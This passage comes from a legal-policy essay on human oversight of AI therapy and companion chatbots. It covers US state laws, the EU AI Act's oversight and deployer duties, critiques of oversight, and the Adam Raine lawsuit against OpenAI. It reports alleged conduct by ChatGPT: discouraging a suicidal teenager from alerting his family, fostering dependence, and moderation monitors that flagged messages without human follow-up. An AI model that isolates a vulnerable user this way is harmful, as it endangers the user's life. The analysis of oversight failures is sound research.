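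The company would have a harder time in Nevada, where the self-help exception protects advertisements and statements about self-help products but does not clearly protect an app that the company specifically programmed to do a therapist's work. A court would have to decide whether coaching someone through these exercises would be professional care if a person did it.

Under SB 243, the company would probably be an operator, because the app sustains a relationship and could meet a user's social needs. The company would need a crisis protocol and would have to refer the user to a crisis service, but it could automate both.

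The result changes if a therapist recommends the app and arranges to read the conversations:

| Law | The app on its own | The app as part of a therapist's care |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Probably lawful as self-help | Probably unlawful, even with close supervision |
| Nevada's AB 406 | Unlawful if the company specifically programmed it to provide professional care | Unlawful if the therapist uses it in direct care |
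| Tennessee's advertising law | Lawful if nobody presents it as a qualified professional | Lawful on the same condition |
| California's SB 243 | Lawful with the required protocol and disclosures | The same duties for the company |

Illinois would therefore probably allow the app if nobody monitors it but forbid it if a trained person does. The Act protects people from companies that sell unsupervised AI as therapy, but for a user who would have used a chatbot anyway, it removes the person best placed to notice that something was wrong.

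### Federal regulators and professional advice

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA had not authorised any such device by then, so no chatbot could have qualified for the exemption SB 903 later proposed. The committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot that a clinician would prescribe for depression, and versions that people could get without a prescription. The committee only advises the agency, so the meeting created no rule about who must supervise these products. The wellness app could probably avoid FDA review, because the agency generally doesn't regulate low-risk products if their makers promote them only for general wellbeing.

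The American Psychological Association issued a health advisory the same month. It advises people not to use generative chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for care from a qualified professional, and encourages clinicians to ask patients whether they use them. Asking is useful, and therapists can legally do it even where they are barred from supervising the chatbot. But they learn only what the patient chooses to tell them, usually days after the patient used the chatbot.

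### Is a licensed therapist the right overseer?

Supporters of these laws want a person with professional judgment who can be held to account. In a press release from Padilla's office, Scott Parker of the California Psychological Association argues that a chatbot cannot provide the "clinical judgment, accountability, and human connection" that psychotherapy requires.

The Therabot trial gives some support to the point about judgment, because someone without training might have missed some of the problems its staff caught. But the team included researchers as well as clinicians, so the trial cannot show that a licence in particular helped them catch those problems.

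The argument about accountability is stronger. A therapist owes clients a duty of care and can lose their licence for neglecting it. Nevada explicitly treats a breach of its AI rules as unprofessional conduct. By comparison, Grow's terms leave the company very little liability. But a licence gives a therapist a reason to be careful only about conversations they can see.

Representative Barbara Hernandez, a supporter of the Illinois Act, compared a therapy chatbot to someone who diagnoses stomach pain while pretending to have medical training, according to Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025). This is a good argument against false claims, which Tennessee's single sentence would be enough to address, but it is not an argument against a therapist openly using a chatbot under supervision.

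Many of the laws' supporters belong to the professions that the laws protect. Associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health agencies sponsored California's SB 903, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The National Association of Social Workers' Nevada chapter says in *AI regulation in Nevada* that it "led the charge" for that state's law. These groups know the risks well, but they also have an interest in protecting their members' jobs.

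The main argument against the laws is that there are too few therapists. If Jacobson's estimate of the shortage is roughly right, many people will never get an appointment. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could deny its residents a safe and effective new treatment. The Therabot results make this plausible, but only for a chatbot that staff supervise.

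Critics also expect people who can't get therapy to turn to general chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) attributes the use of AI for mental health partly to an overburdened care system, and names companion chatbots among the tools people use. This shows that people turn to chatbots when care is scarce, but not that a ban makes more of them do so. Comparing chatbot use in Illinois and a similar state before and after August 2025 would be a better test.

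A ban on supervised chatbots limits how many people a therapist can reach. As a rough calculation, a therapist with 30 clinical hours a week can hold 36 sessions of 50 minutes, or follow 360 people by spending five minutes a week reviewing each person's chatbot conversations. Five minutes may be too little for someone in serious difficulty, and the therapist would still need time to respond when something was wrong. Even so, therapists could reach far more people by combining sessions with reviews. SB 903 might have allowed this in California, depending on how strictly regulators read "review and approval", but the Illinois Act rules it out.

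## The EU AI Act and the duty to assign an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign suitable people to oversee it. Unlike the Illinois law, it does not give this job to a particular profession. If a therapy chatbot counts as high-risk, a clinic that offers it to patients would have to assign an overseer, but a patient who uses the same chatbot at home would not, and the Act does not clearly require anyone else to assign one for that patient.

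These duties do not bind anyone yet. The EU has postponed them, and for medical devices they now begin in August 2028.

### What the provider builds and whom the deployer assigns

The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Before selling a system, the provider must decide which oversight measures the system needs. The provider can build a measure into the product, such as a button that pauses the chat. It can also leave a measure to the deployer, for example by instructing clinics to have a clinician review flagged conversations. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

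Article 14 only ensures that someone could oversee the system. The duty to find that person is in the European Commission's *Article 26*, under which deployers must choose people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these terms. For a clinic with a therapy chatbot, they might mean:

- competence: the overseer can recognise a reply that would harm a depressed patient
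- training: the overseer has learned how this particular chatbot tends to fail
- authority: the overseer can suspend the chatbot without first asking a manager
- support: the overseer has enough working time for the task, suitable software and a colleague to cover absences.

The clinic would also have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the chatbot and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the clinic had reason to think that the chatbot presented a risk even when used as instructed, the clinic would have to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Otherwise the clinic may organise oversight as it likes, so it could appoint one psychologist or a team.

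This is close to the explicit assignment that Gaube and colleagues consider essential to oversight. However, a clinic could easily treat it as paperwork. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. Such a chart does not show who reads the chatbot's conversations or whether that person can stop the chatbot.

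Neither article sets a deadline for reading a conversation. A weekly review might be proportionate for a chatbot that teaches better sleep habits, but it would be hard to defend for one that talks to suicidal patients.

If a clinic appoints no overseer, the clinic is at fault. Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 26. The Act places no separate duty on the individual overseer, although employment law or professional rules might.

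### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14(4) requires the provider to design the system so that the people the deployer assigns to oversee it can do five things. The examples in the right-hand column are not part of the Act.

| The overseer can | In a clinic with a therapy chatbot |
|---|---|
| (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it often misses indirect references to suicide, and look for them |
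| (b) remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Read a conversation critically even if the software has scored it as good |
| (c) interpret its output correctly | Know whether "low risk" means that the patient is safe or only that the software found no warning signs |
| (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Withdraw the chatbot from a patient, or correct its advice |
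| (e) intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Pause the chat and make sure the patient can reach a person |

The provider must enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so some systems may need less. The European Commission's 2021 proposal expected overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The final Act changed this to the weaker "properly understand", which is more realistic because even the developers of a large language model don't fully understand it.

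Some of the wording fits machines better than conversations. An overseer can reverse a decision to reject a loan, but cannot take back a message that a patient has read. The "safe state" is also hard to identify. A lift is usually safe when it stands still, but the developers of Clare and Therabot disagreed about whether stopping the chat is safe for a user in crisis.

Abilities (a) to (c) mostly concern knowledge, while (d) and (e) concern the power to change the outcome. The list leaves out two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, the overseer's intentions and self-control, though "support" in Article 26 could include reasonable shifts. A clinic could appoint a manager whose bonus depends on how many patients use the chatbot. That manager might have all five abilities and still be reluctant to switch it off.

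### Two people to confirm a face match

The Act sets a minimum number of overseers for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

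Suppose a concert venue lawfully uses such a system to spot people it has banned, and each staff member wrongly accepts one in five false matches. If their mistakes were independent, two people would both accept only one false match in 25. But a blurred photograph that misleads one person will often mislead the other, so the real figure would probably be between one in 25 and one in five. Requiring two people to agree also means more missed matches. If each wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, the venue would lose up to 19% of them.

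The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In those settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Nothing similar applies to a therapy chatbot. One assigned person could be enough, however many patients use it.

### Why the user at home has no duty to oversee

The definition of a deployer in Article 3(4) excludes personal non-professional use. Article 2(10), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, repeats this exception for individuals whose use is "purely" personal. That word suggests that the self-employed person with a single chatbot account would still have a deployer's duties, at least for client work.

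The 2021 proposal had the same exception but called the deployer a "user". This was confusing because a patient using a chatbot at home was not a "user" in the legal sense. The European Parliament replaced the word with "deployer" in its negotiating position of June 2023, and the final Act kept the change.

The renaming did not change who was excluded, but the negotiations added a requirement that those still covered assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support. The proposal had required "users" to follow the provider's instructions and left them to organise the oversight measures the provider indicated.

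Excluding private individuals makes sense because a patient with depression might otherwise have to arrange their own training, keep logs for six months and report incidents to a regulator. The European Commission's *Recital 13*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, notes that a system may affect people other than its deployer. A clinic's patients are such people, and the clinic's duty to assign an overseer helps to protect them, but a patient using a system at home has no deployer to protect them.

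The same problem arises with toys, as Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out to the Dagstuhl seminar. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that consumer products can be high-risk. A toy can qualify if the law considers it risky enough to need outside assessment and it contains AI as a safety component, meaning AI that prevents harm or could endanger someone if it failed. Harm includes serious psychological trauma. Software that only recommends music would not count as a safety component. But even if a talking toy were high-risk, the parents who bought it would not be deployers, so they would have no duty to oversee it.

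### A therapy chatbot in three settings

If a therapy chatbot is high-risk, it is usually because EU medical device law covers it and requires an independent body to assess it before sale. A device whose risk is low enough for its manufacturer to certify it alone does not qualify on this basis.

Whether the chatbot is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states in the instructions, advertising and other materials. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, software intended to "assess, monitor, and manage depression" counts, while software for lifestyle and wellbeing does not. The website adds that the two can be hard to tell apart because devices for depression may contain the same mood questionnaires and exercises as wellness apps.

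The table assumes that the high-risk duties already apply.

| Setting | Do the high-risk duties apply? | Who must assign an overseer? |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic treats patients with a chatbot that is a certified medical device | Yes, to the provider and the clinic | The clinic |
| A patient downloads the same chatbot | Yes, but only to the provider | Probably nobody |
| Someone uses a general chatbot for comfort | Usually not | Nobody |

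#### The clinic

The clinic uses the chatbot under its own authority, so it is the deployer and must assign someone to oversee it. That person does not have to be the patient's own therapist or hold any particular licence.

Article 26 does not require the overseer to be an employee. An automated insulin pump would probably be high-risk for the same reason as the chatbot. A hospital that counted as the pump's deployer could argue that a trained patient has the competence and authority to oversee it in real time. The argument would be much weaker for a therapy chatbot, whose users rarely have comparable training.

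#### The patient at home

The chatbot remains high-risk when a patient downloads it, because the classification depends on the product, not on who uses it. The provider must still manage risks, record events and design the chatbot so that people can oversee it. The provider must also collect and review experience from the chatbot's use, which is a form of systemic oversight. The provider's employees might discover after a month that the chatbot handles eating disorders badly, and correct it for future patients.

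But Article 14(4) requires the provider to equip people whom a deployer has assigned to oversee the system, and this chatbot has no deployer. The provider could build in a pause button and a crisis alert with no one to answer the alert.

It is unclear from the text whether a company that runs the chatbot on its own servers is a deployer as well as a provider, and would therefore have to assign an overseer. A lawyer could argue that it is, because it uses the chatbot under its own authority. But the definitions published by the European Commission distinguish supplying a system to someone else from putting it into service for one's own use, and a company that sells an app to patients seems to be supplying it.

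The answer could also change if a therapist becomes involved. A therapist who only recommends the app probably does not deploy it, but a practice that sets up the patient's account, chooses the exercises and follows progress on a dashboard probably does. The Act therefore gives a cautious practice a reason to recommend the app and do nothing more, although the patient would be safer if the practice stayed involved.

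#### The general chatbot

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT can become a medical device because of how its provider markets it, but not merely because someone asks it for help with loneliness. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system would count as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. For example, a company that advertised its chatbot with stories of people who recovered from depression could hardly deny that the chatbot had a medical purpose.

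The consequences are less clear for a company that says nothing about therapy. According to the same guidelines, the AI Act does not extend medical device law to new products, and medical device law covers only products with a specific medical purpose. Silence alone would probably not make a general chatbot a medical device.

A voice chatbot could also be high-risk if it performs emotion recognition, which is listed in Annex III of the Act among the high-risk uses outside product law. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which comes from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. A companion designed to detect sadness in a person's voice might qualify, but one that infers sadness from typed words would not. Even if the companion were high-risk, a person using it at home would not be a deployer.

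In an online Q&A, the European Commission lists chatbots and AI social companions among the systems with transparency duties. Their providers must make sure people know they are talking to AI. A notice at the start of a conversation may not be enough for someone who is distressed or becoming attached to the chatbot, so the provider may have to repeat it. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, which may include risks to public mental health, and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a person to oversee individual conversations.

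### The prohibited therapy chatbot

Some chatbots would be illegal under the Act no matter who oversaw them. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that offers support to people with mental disabilities but exploits their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products or nudge them into harmful behaviour. The ban applies even if the company did not intend this, because it covers systems with either "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour.

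The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities has applied since February 2025 and covers general chatbots and private users. It may therefore be more useful to a patient at home than the rules on human oversight. But it deals only with exploitation, and a chatbot that fails to detect a suicidal message and replies with cheerful advice is dangerous but may not be exploiting anyone's vulnerability in the Article 5 sense.

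### When the duties begin

The EU delayed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
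|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are talking to AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

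Systems on the market before the cut-off generally fall under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. A chatbot may therefore soon lose this exemption if its provider regularly replaces the underlying model.

A separate reform could remove the clinic's duty before it applies. The European Commission has proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that the Act's substantive requirements for high-risk systems would then no longer apply to these devices. Those requirements include Articles 14 and 26, so the clinic in the example would have no duty under the Act to assign an overseer. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, notes that the Commission could later bring back some of the requirements through additional rules.

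Supporters of the change argue that overlapping rules slow innovation and delay patients' access to useful devices. The campaign group Health Action International objected to a similar plan from two parliamentary committees in *Medical AI at Risk*, arguing that medical AI would still be called high-risk but lose the safeguards that give the label meaning. The chatbot would still need its certificate under medical device law, but patients would lose the AI Act's explicit requirement that a deployer appoint a competent overseer. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote on the wider reform in December.

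There is little official advice on how to choose or train an overseer. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with whether a system is high-risk, and they are not binding. The target for the final version is the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The Commission plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14.

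The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have also been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The standard's wording could therefore matter more to the patient than the general terms of Article 14.

### Can a legal duty produce good oversight?

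*'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act: what, when and by whom?* (Lena Enqvist, 2023) examined the 2021 proposal for the Act. It was difficult to tell from the proposal who should oversee a system, because it concentrated on the provider's design even though people in other organisations would do the overseeing. Article 26(2) now partly answers this question by requiring the deployer to choose a suitable overseer, but it does not help where there is no deployer.

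Johann Laux, one of Gaube's co-authors, assumes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) that overseers are likely to fail. Laux points out that they may lack competence or have bad incentives, and that the Act gives little guidance on making them effective. Democracies deal with fallible officials through limited terms, collective decisions and transparency, and Laux proposes applying such principles to oversight. A clinic might rotate its reviewers, have two of them read the same sample of conversations, and publish how often they disagree. These precautions could also expose the manager with the bonus, whom Article 14(4) would not rule out, but they would take extra staff time, which a small practice may not have.

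*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), by Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, examines ability (b), awareness of the tendency to rely too much on AI. They criticise the Act for placing this duty mainly on providers, because the deployer's working conditions can also cause the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot stop a clinic from giving its reviewer 200 conversations to read in one morning. They also question whether a duty to make people aware is enough, and how an authority would enforce it. They suggest that European standards should draw on current research on how people work with AI, and hold both providers and deployers to account.

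Article 26 already requires deployers to provide training and support, so an authority could argue that an impossible workload breaches that duty. Requiring companies to eliminate a bias that affects even experienced radiologists would be unreasonable. But the simulation by Biro and colleagues suggests that requiring only a warning would probably not be enough.

Ben Green raises a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have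 a say before the agency adopted the algorithm.

This criticism applies to the clinic if patients feel reassured by the chatbot's certificate while the assigned psychologist has no time to read anything. It is weaker against the Act as a whole, for two reasons. Green studied government algorithms, which people often cannot refuse, whereas many patients can choose whether to use a chatbot. The Act also treats oversight as a safeguard for risks that remain after other measures, such as risk management and accuracy requirements. Oversight is not meant to make up for a bad system, although a company could still try to use it that way.

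Gaube and colleagues accept part of the criticism, citing Green for the point that oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings, but they still think organisations can design effective oversight in others. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes further and claims there is no evidence that human oversight works. That claim is too strong, because staff in the Therabot trial did catch and correct bad replies, even if they may have missed others.

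Much of the dispute therefore depends on what regulators accept as proof. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector using a checklist might pass the clinic with the overworked psychologist because it has a named overseer, a training certificate and a pause button.

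In an experiment, the inspector might mix simulated dangerous conversations with real ones and record how many the overseer catches, and how quickly. This is close to the evidence Green wants, but it takes a lot of work. If the overseer caught 18 of 20 simulated conversations, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Narrowing that range to about 87% to 93% would take nearly 400 simulated conversations, and the clinic might have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model.

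## Adam Raine and the user's responsibility under the terms of use

Neither the EU AI Act nor the state therapy laws clearly require anyone to oversee a general chatbot used at home, but chatbots' terms of use often make the user responsible for checking the answers. OpenAI has relied on such terms in defending a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California.

Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was writing to it about anxiety and loneliness, and he later wrote about suicide. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT's design was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger and that the company was negligent. They want damages and a court order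 requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

Much of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC. The family has yet to prove its allegations at trial. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 it reported that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

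### What the automated monitor recorded

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software analysed every message and image in Raine's conversations and estimated how likely each was to involve self-harm, violence or sexual content. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The rate rose from two or three flagged messages a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

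ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details about a user between conversations, had recorded that Raine was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT.

The monitor also failed in Raine's last conversation, when it scored an image at 0% for self-harm risk despite months of earlier flagged messages. The complaint cites OpenAI documentation that puts the software's accuracy in detecting self-harm content at up to 99.8%, but a general accuracy figure is little guide to a single case. Software that assessed the whole history would have had much more evidence than the image alone, and the family alleges that OpenAI had the technology to do this.

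The complaint does not describe anyone at OpenAI seeing the flagged messages. It alleges that the company could have stopped dangerous conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, but chose not to when the subject was suicide. ChatGPT never ended a conversation with Raine. His parents found the chats when they searched his devices after his death.

Reviewing this one user's most alarming messages would have taken little time, because only 23 in about seven months scored above 90% confidence.

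Raine's family might also have stepped in if they had known. He wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and suggested making the chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". If the complaint quotes this exchange fairly, the chatbot discouraged him from alerting the people best placed to help.

A member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times that users find it jarring when a chatbot cuts them off, so the company trained ChatGPT to continue such conversations while directing users to helplines, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Therabot's developers made a similar choice, but their staff also called or texted the user at the same time. The complaint does not mention any such call to Raine.

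### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It described the death as a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company made several points about Raine's history and his use of the chatbot:

- ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times, as Carrier Management (2025) reports.
- He had told the chatbot that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it.
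- He had also told it that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).
- He had broken the terms of use.

OpenAI argued that any cause of the harm lay at least partly in Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. An NBC News report, reposted as *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, quotes the passage.

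The terms that OpenAI cited restrict use of ChatGPT by people under 18 and prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. They also forbid users to bypass safeguards, which OpenAI claims Raine did, according to a TechCrunch report reposted as *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

Under OpenAI's terms, users also agree that they "will not rely on output as a sole source of truth or factual information", according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* notes that they agree to use ChatGPT at their "sole risk". An OpenAI help page also warns users to verify what ChatGPT tells them.

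The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Cuthbertson, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claiming he violated terms and conditions*).

The 100 referrals are OpenAI's best evidence that ChatGPT did not ignore the danger. They also suggest that the software repeatedly detected signs of trouble without anyone finding out whether Raine had followed the advice. A therapist whose client had disregarded the same suggestion 50 times would presumably try something else, and in some circumstances would have to. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) notes that a human therapist would have had to report that another ChatGPT user who died, a 29-year-old woman, was a danger to herself.

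### Assigning oversight or shifting liability

A company that tells users to check a chatbot's answers can defend the instruction on practical grounds. In hundreds of millions of private conversations, only the user sees every reply and can stop at any time. The warning that answers may be wrong is also true, and it is useful for many questions. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a tax deadline, for example, can confirm the date on the tax office's website in a minute.

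Fairness is also a reason to give users some responsibility. Manufacturers can't control everything their customers do, which is why product liability law usually lets them argue that a customer misused a product in a way they could not have foreseen. If users carried no responsibility, OpenAI might have staff read far more private conversations, or make ChatGPT refuse to discuss distress. Some people who benefit from talking to it would then lose that option.

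These arguments are much weaker when the subject is suicide. The "sole source of truth" clause deals with facts, which a user can check elsewhere. The family's case is largely about encouragement and emotional dependence, and a lonely teenager has no independent source for checking whether a chatbot's affection is good for him. People in danger are also the most likely to break a rule against asking about self-harm, so the rule removes the company's responsibility for those who most need protection.

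OpenAI could hardly call such conversations unforeseeable, since it had written instructions for how ChatGPT should handle them and ran software to detect them. It might answer that it foresaw the topic but not the particular ways it claims Raine got around the safeguards. A court would need the full transcripts to judge that.

Whatever a court decides about liability, the terms did not make Raine an overseer as Gaube and colleagues use the word, because they gave him neither training nor a duty to watch for dangerous replies. He was no better placed to meet the four conditions of effective oversight than the patient writing to a chatbot late at night. In particular, he lacked knowledge. OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but published it on 26 August 2025, more than four months after his death.

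A healthy adult would also have trouble judging how safe the chatbot was. According to the complaint, GPT-4o, the model Raine used, scored 100% on a self-harm safety test that used single prompts, but 73.5% when the test used longer exchanges. A user who tried a few questions and got sensible answers would have learned little about how the chatbot behaved after several hundred messages.

We can distinguish oversight from a transfer of liability by asking what would change without the arrangement. Patients with insulin pumps would make more mistakes without the training that clinics give. Raine's conversations would almost certainly have gone the same way if the terms had no clause about relying on output, and only the lawsuit would be different. A court could therefore accept OpenAI's defence without finding that anyone had overseen ChatGPT.

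### What the courts have decided

An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, came closer to producing an answer. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after using chatbots on Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

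Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and rejected the defendants' argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the case. The ruling came before trial and assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, so she still had to prove that the chatbot was defective and had caused her son's death.

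In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle a lawsuit linked to a teen's suicide. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also agreed to settle four other cases, Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They did not disclose the terms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*.

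The settlements left no ruling on whether a chatbot company owes its users human oversight, or on how much responsibility it can shift to them through its terms of use. The 2025 decision makes it harder for companies to get similar cases dismissed early by arguing that a chatbot's output is protected speech, although courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

The Raine case has moved slowly. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI in California and paused them until a trial judge took over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of them from the lawyers' request. Five of these concern deaths. Raine and a 17-year-old were minors, but the other three people were 23, 26 and 48, so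 protections for children alone would not have covered them.

In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). His decision organises the litigation but does not settle whether the terms of use protect OpenAI.

More cases followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits by the attorneys general of eight states, along with four private suits that the organisation behind them expects to join the California proceeding. One of the new private cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Florida had already sued in June, so courts in nine states may now consider similar claims and could reach different conclusions. Law360's *OpenAI Says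 ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI is also contesting a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone.

### Parents and trusted contacts

Since Raine's death, OpenAI has given people close to a user a role in responding to a crisis. In September 2025, it introduced parental controls that let a parent or guardian link their account to a teenager's, set "blackout hours" when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the teenager shows signs of acute distress.

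OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar feature for adults, which the company began to release on 7 May 2026. It works as follows:

1. The user nominates one adult, such as a friend or relative. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it.
2. If software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests how to begin.
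3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app. It explains that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in. It includes a link to advice on difficult conversations but no part of the chat.

| | Parent alerts | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the alert? | A parent or guardian with a linked account | An adult whom the user chose and who accepted |
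| Does a person check first? | The 2026 announcement doesn't specify | Yes, a trained reviewer |
| How fast? | The announcement doesn't specify | OpenAI aims to complete the review within an hour |
| What can the recipient do? | Talk to the teenager, find help, limit hours of use | Contact the user and help them find support |

OpenAI presents Trusted Contact as an extension of the parent alerts, so both may use the same kind of review. The one-hour target is much faster than anything Grow Therapy asks of its therapists, but it is only a target, and it covers only the review. The contact still has to notice the message and reach the user, and nobody is required to be awake at night to answer it.

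Trusted contacts come closer to having an assigned role than users who accept terms of service, because they receive an explanation and can refuse. But they don't oversee the chatbot, since they can't see whether its replies are making things worse and can't pause it. The company's reviewers examine the situation and decide whether to intervene by alerting the contact. The announcement does not mention reviewers correcting a reply or stopping a conversation, so sending the alert may be the only way they can intervene.

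Parents have somewhat more control, since they can restrict when a teenager uses ChatGPT, but their knowledge depends heavily on what the company tells them. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. A parent who believes a product is safe has little reason to link an account or ask what the teenager is discussing.

These features might have helped Raine, but only under certain conditions. He would still have been too young for Trusted Contact. A parent alert would have required a linked account and a monitor that passed on what it found. His last conversation took place before dawn, when his parents might not have seen a message in time. The earlier flags offered a better opportunity, because an alert in December would have given the family about four months to talk to him and find treatment.

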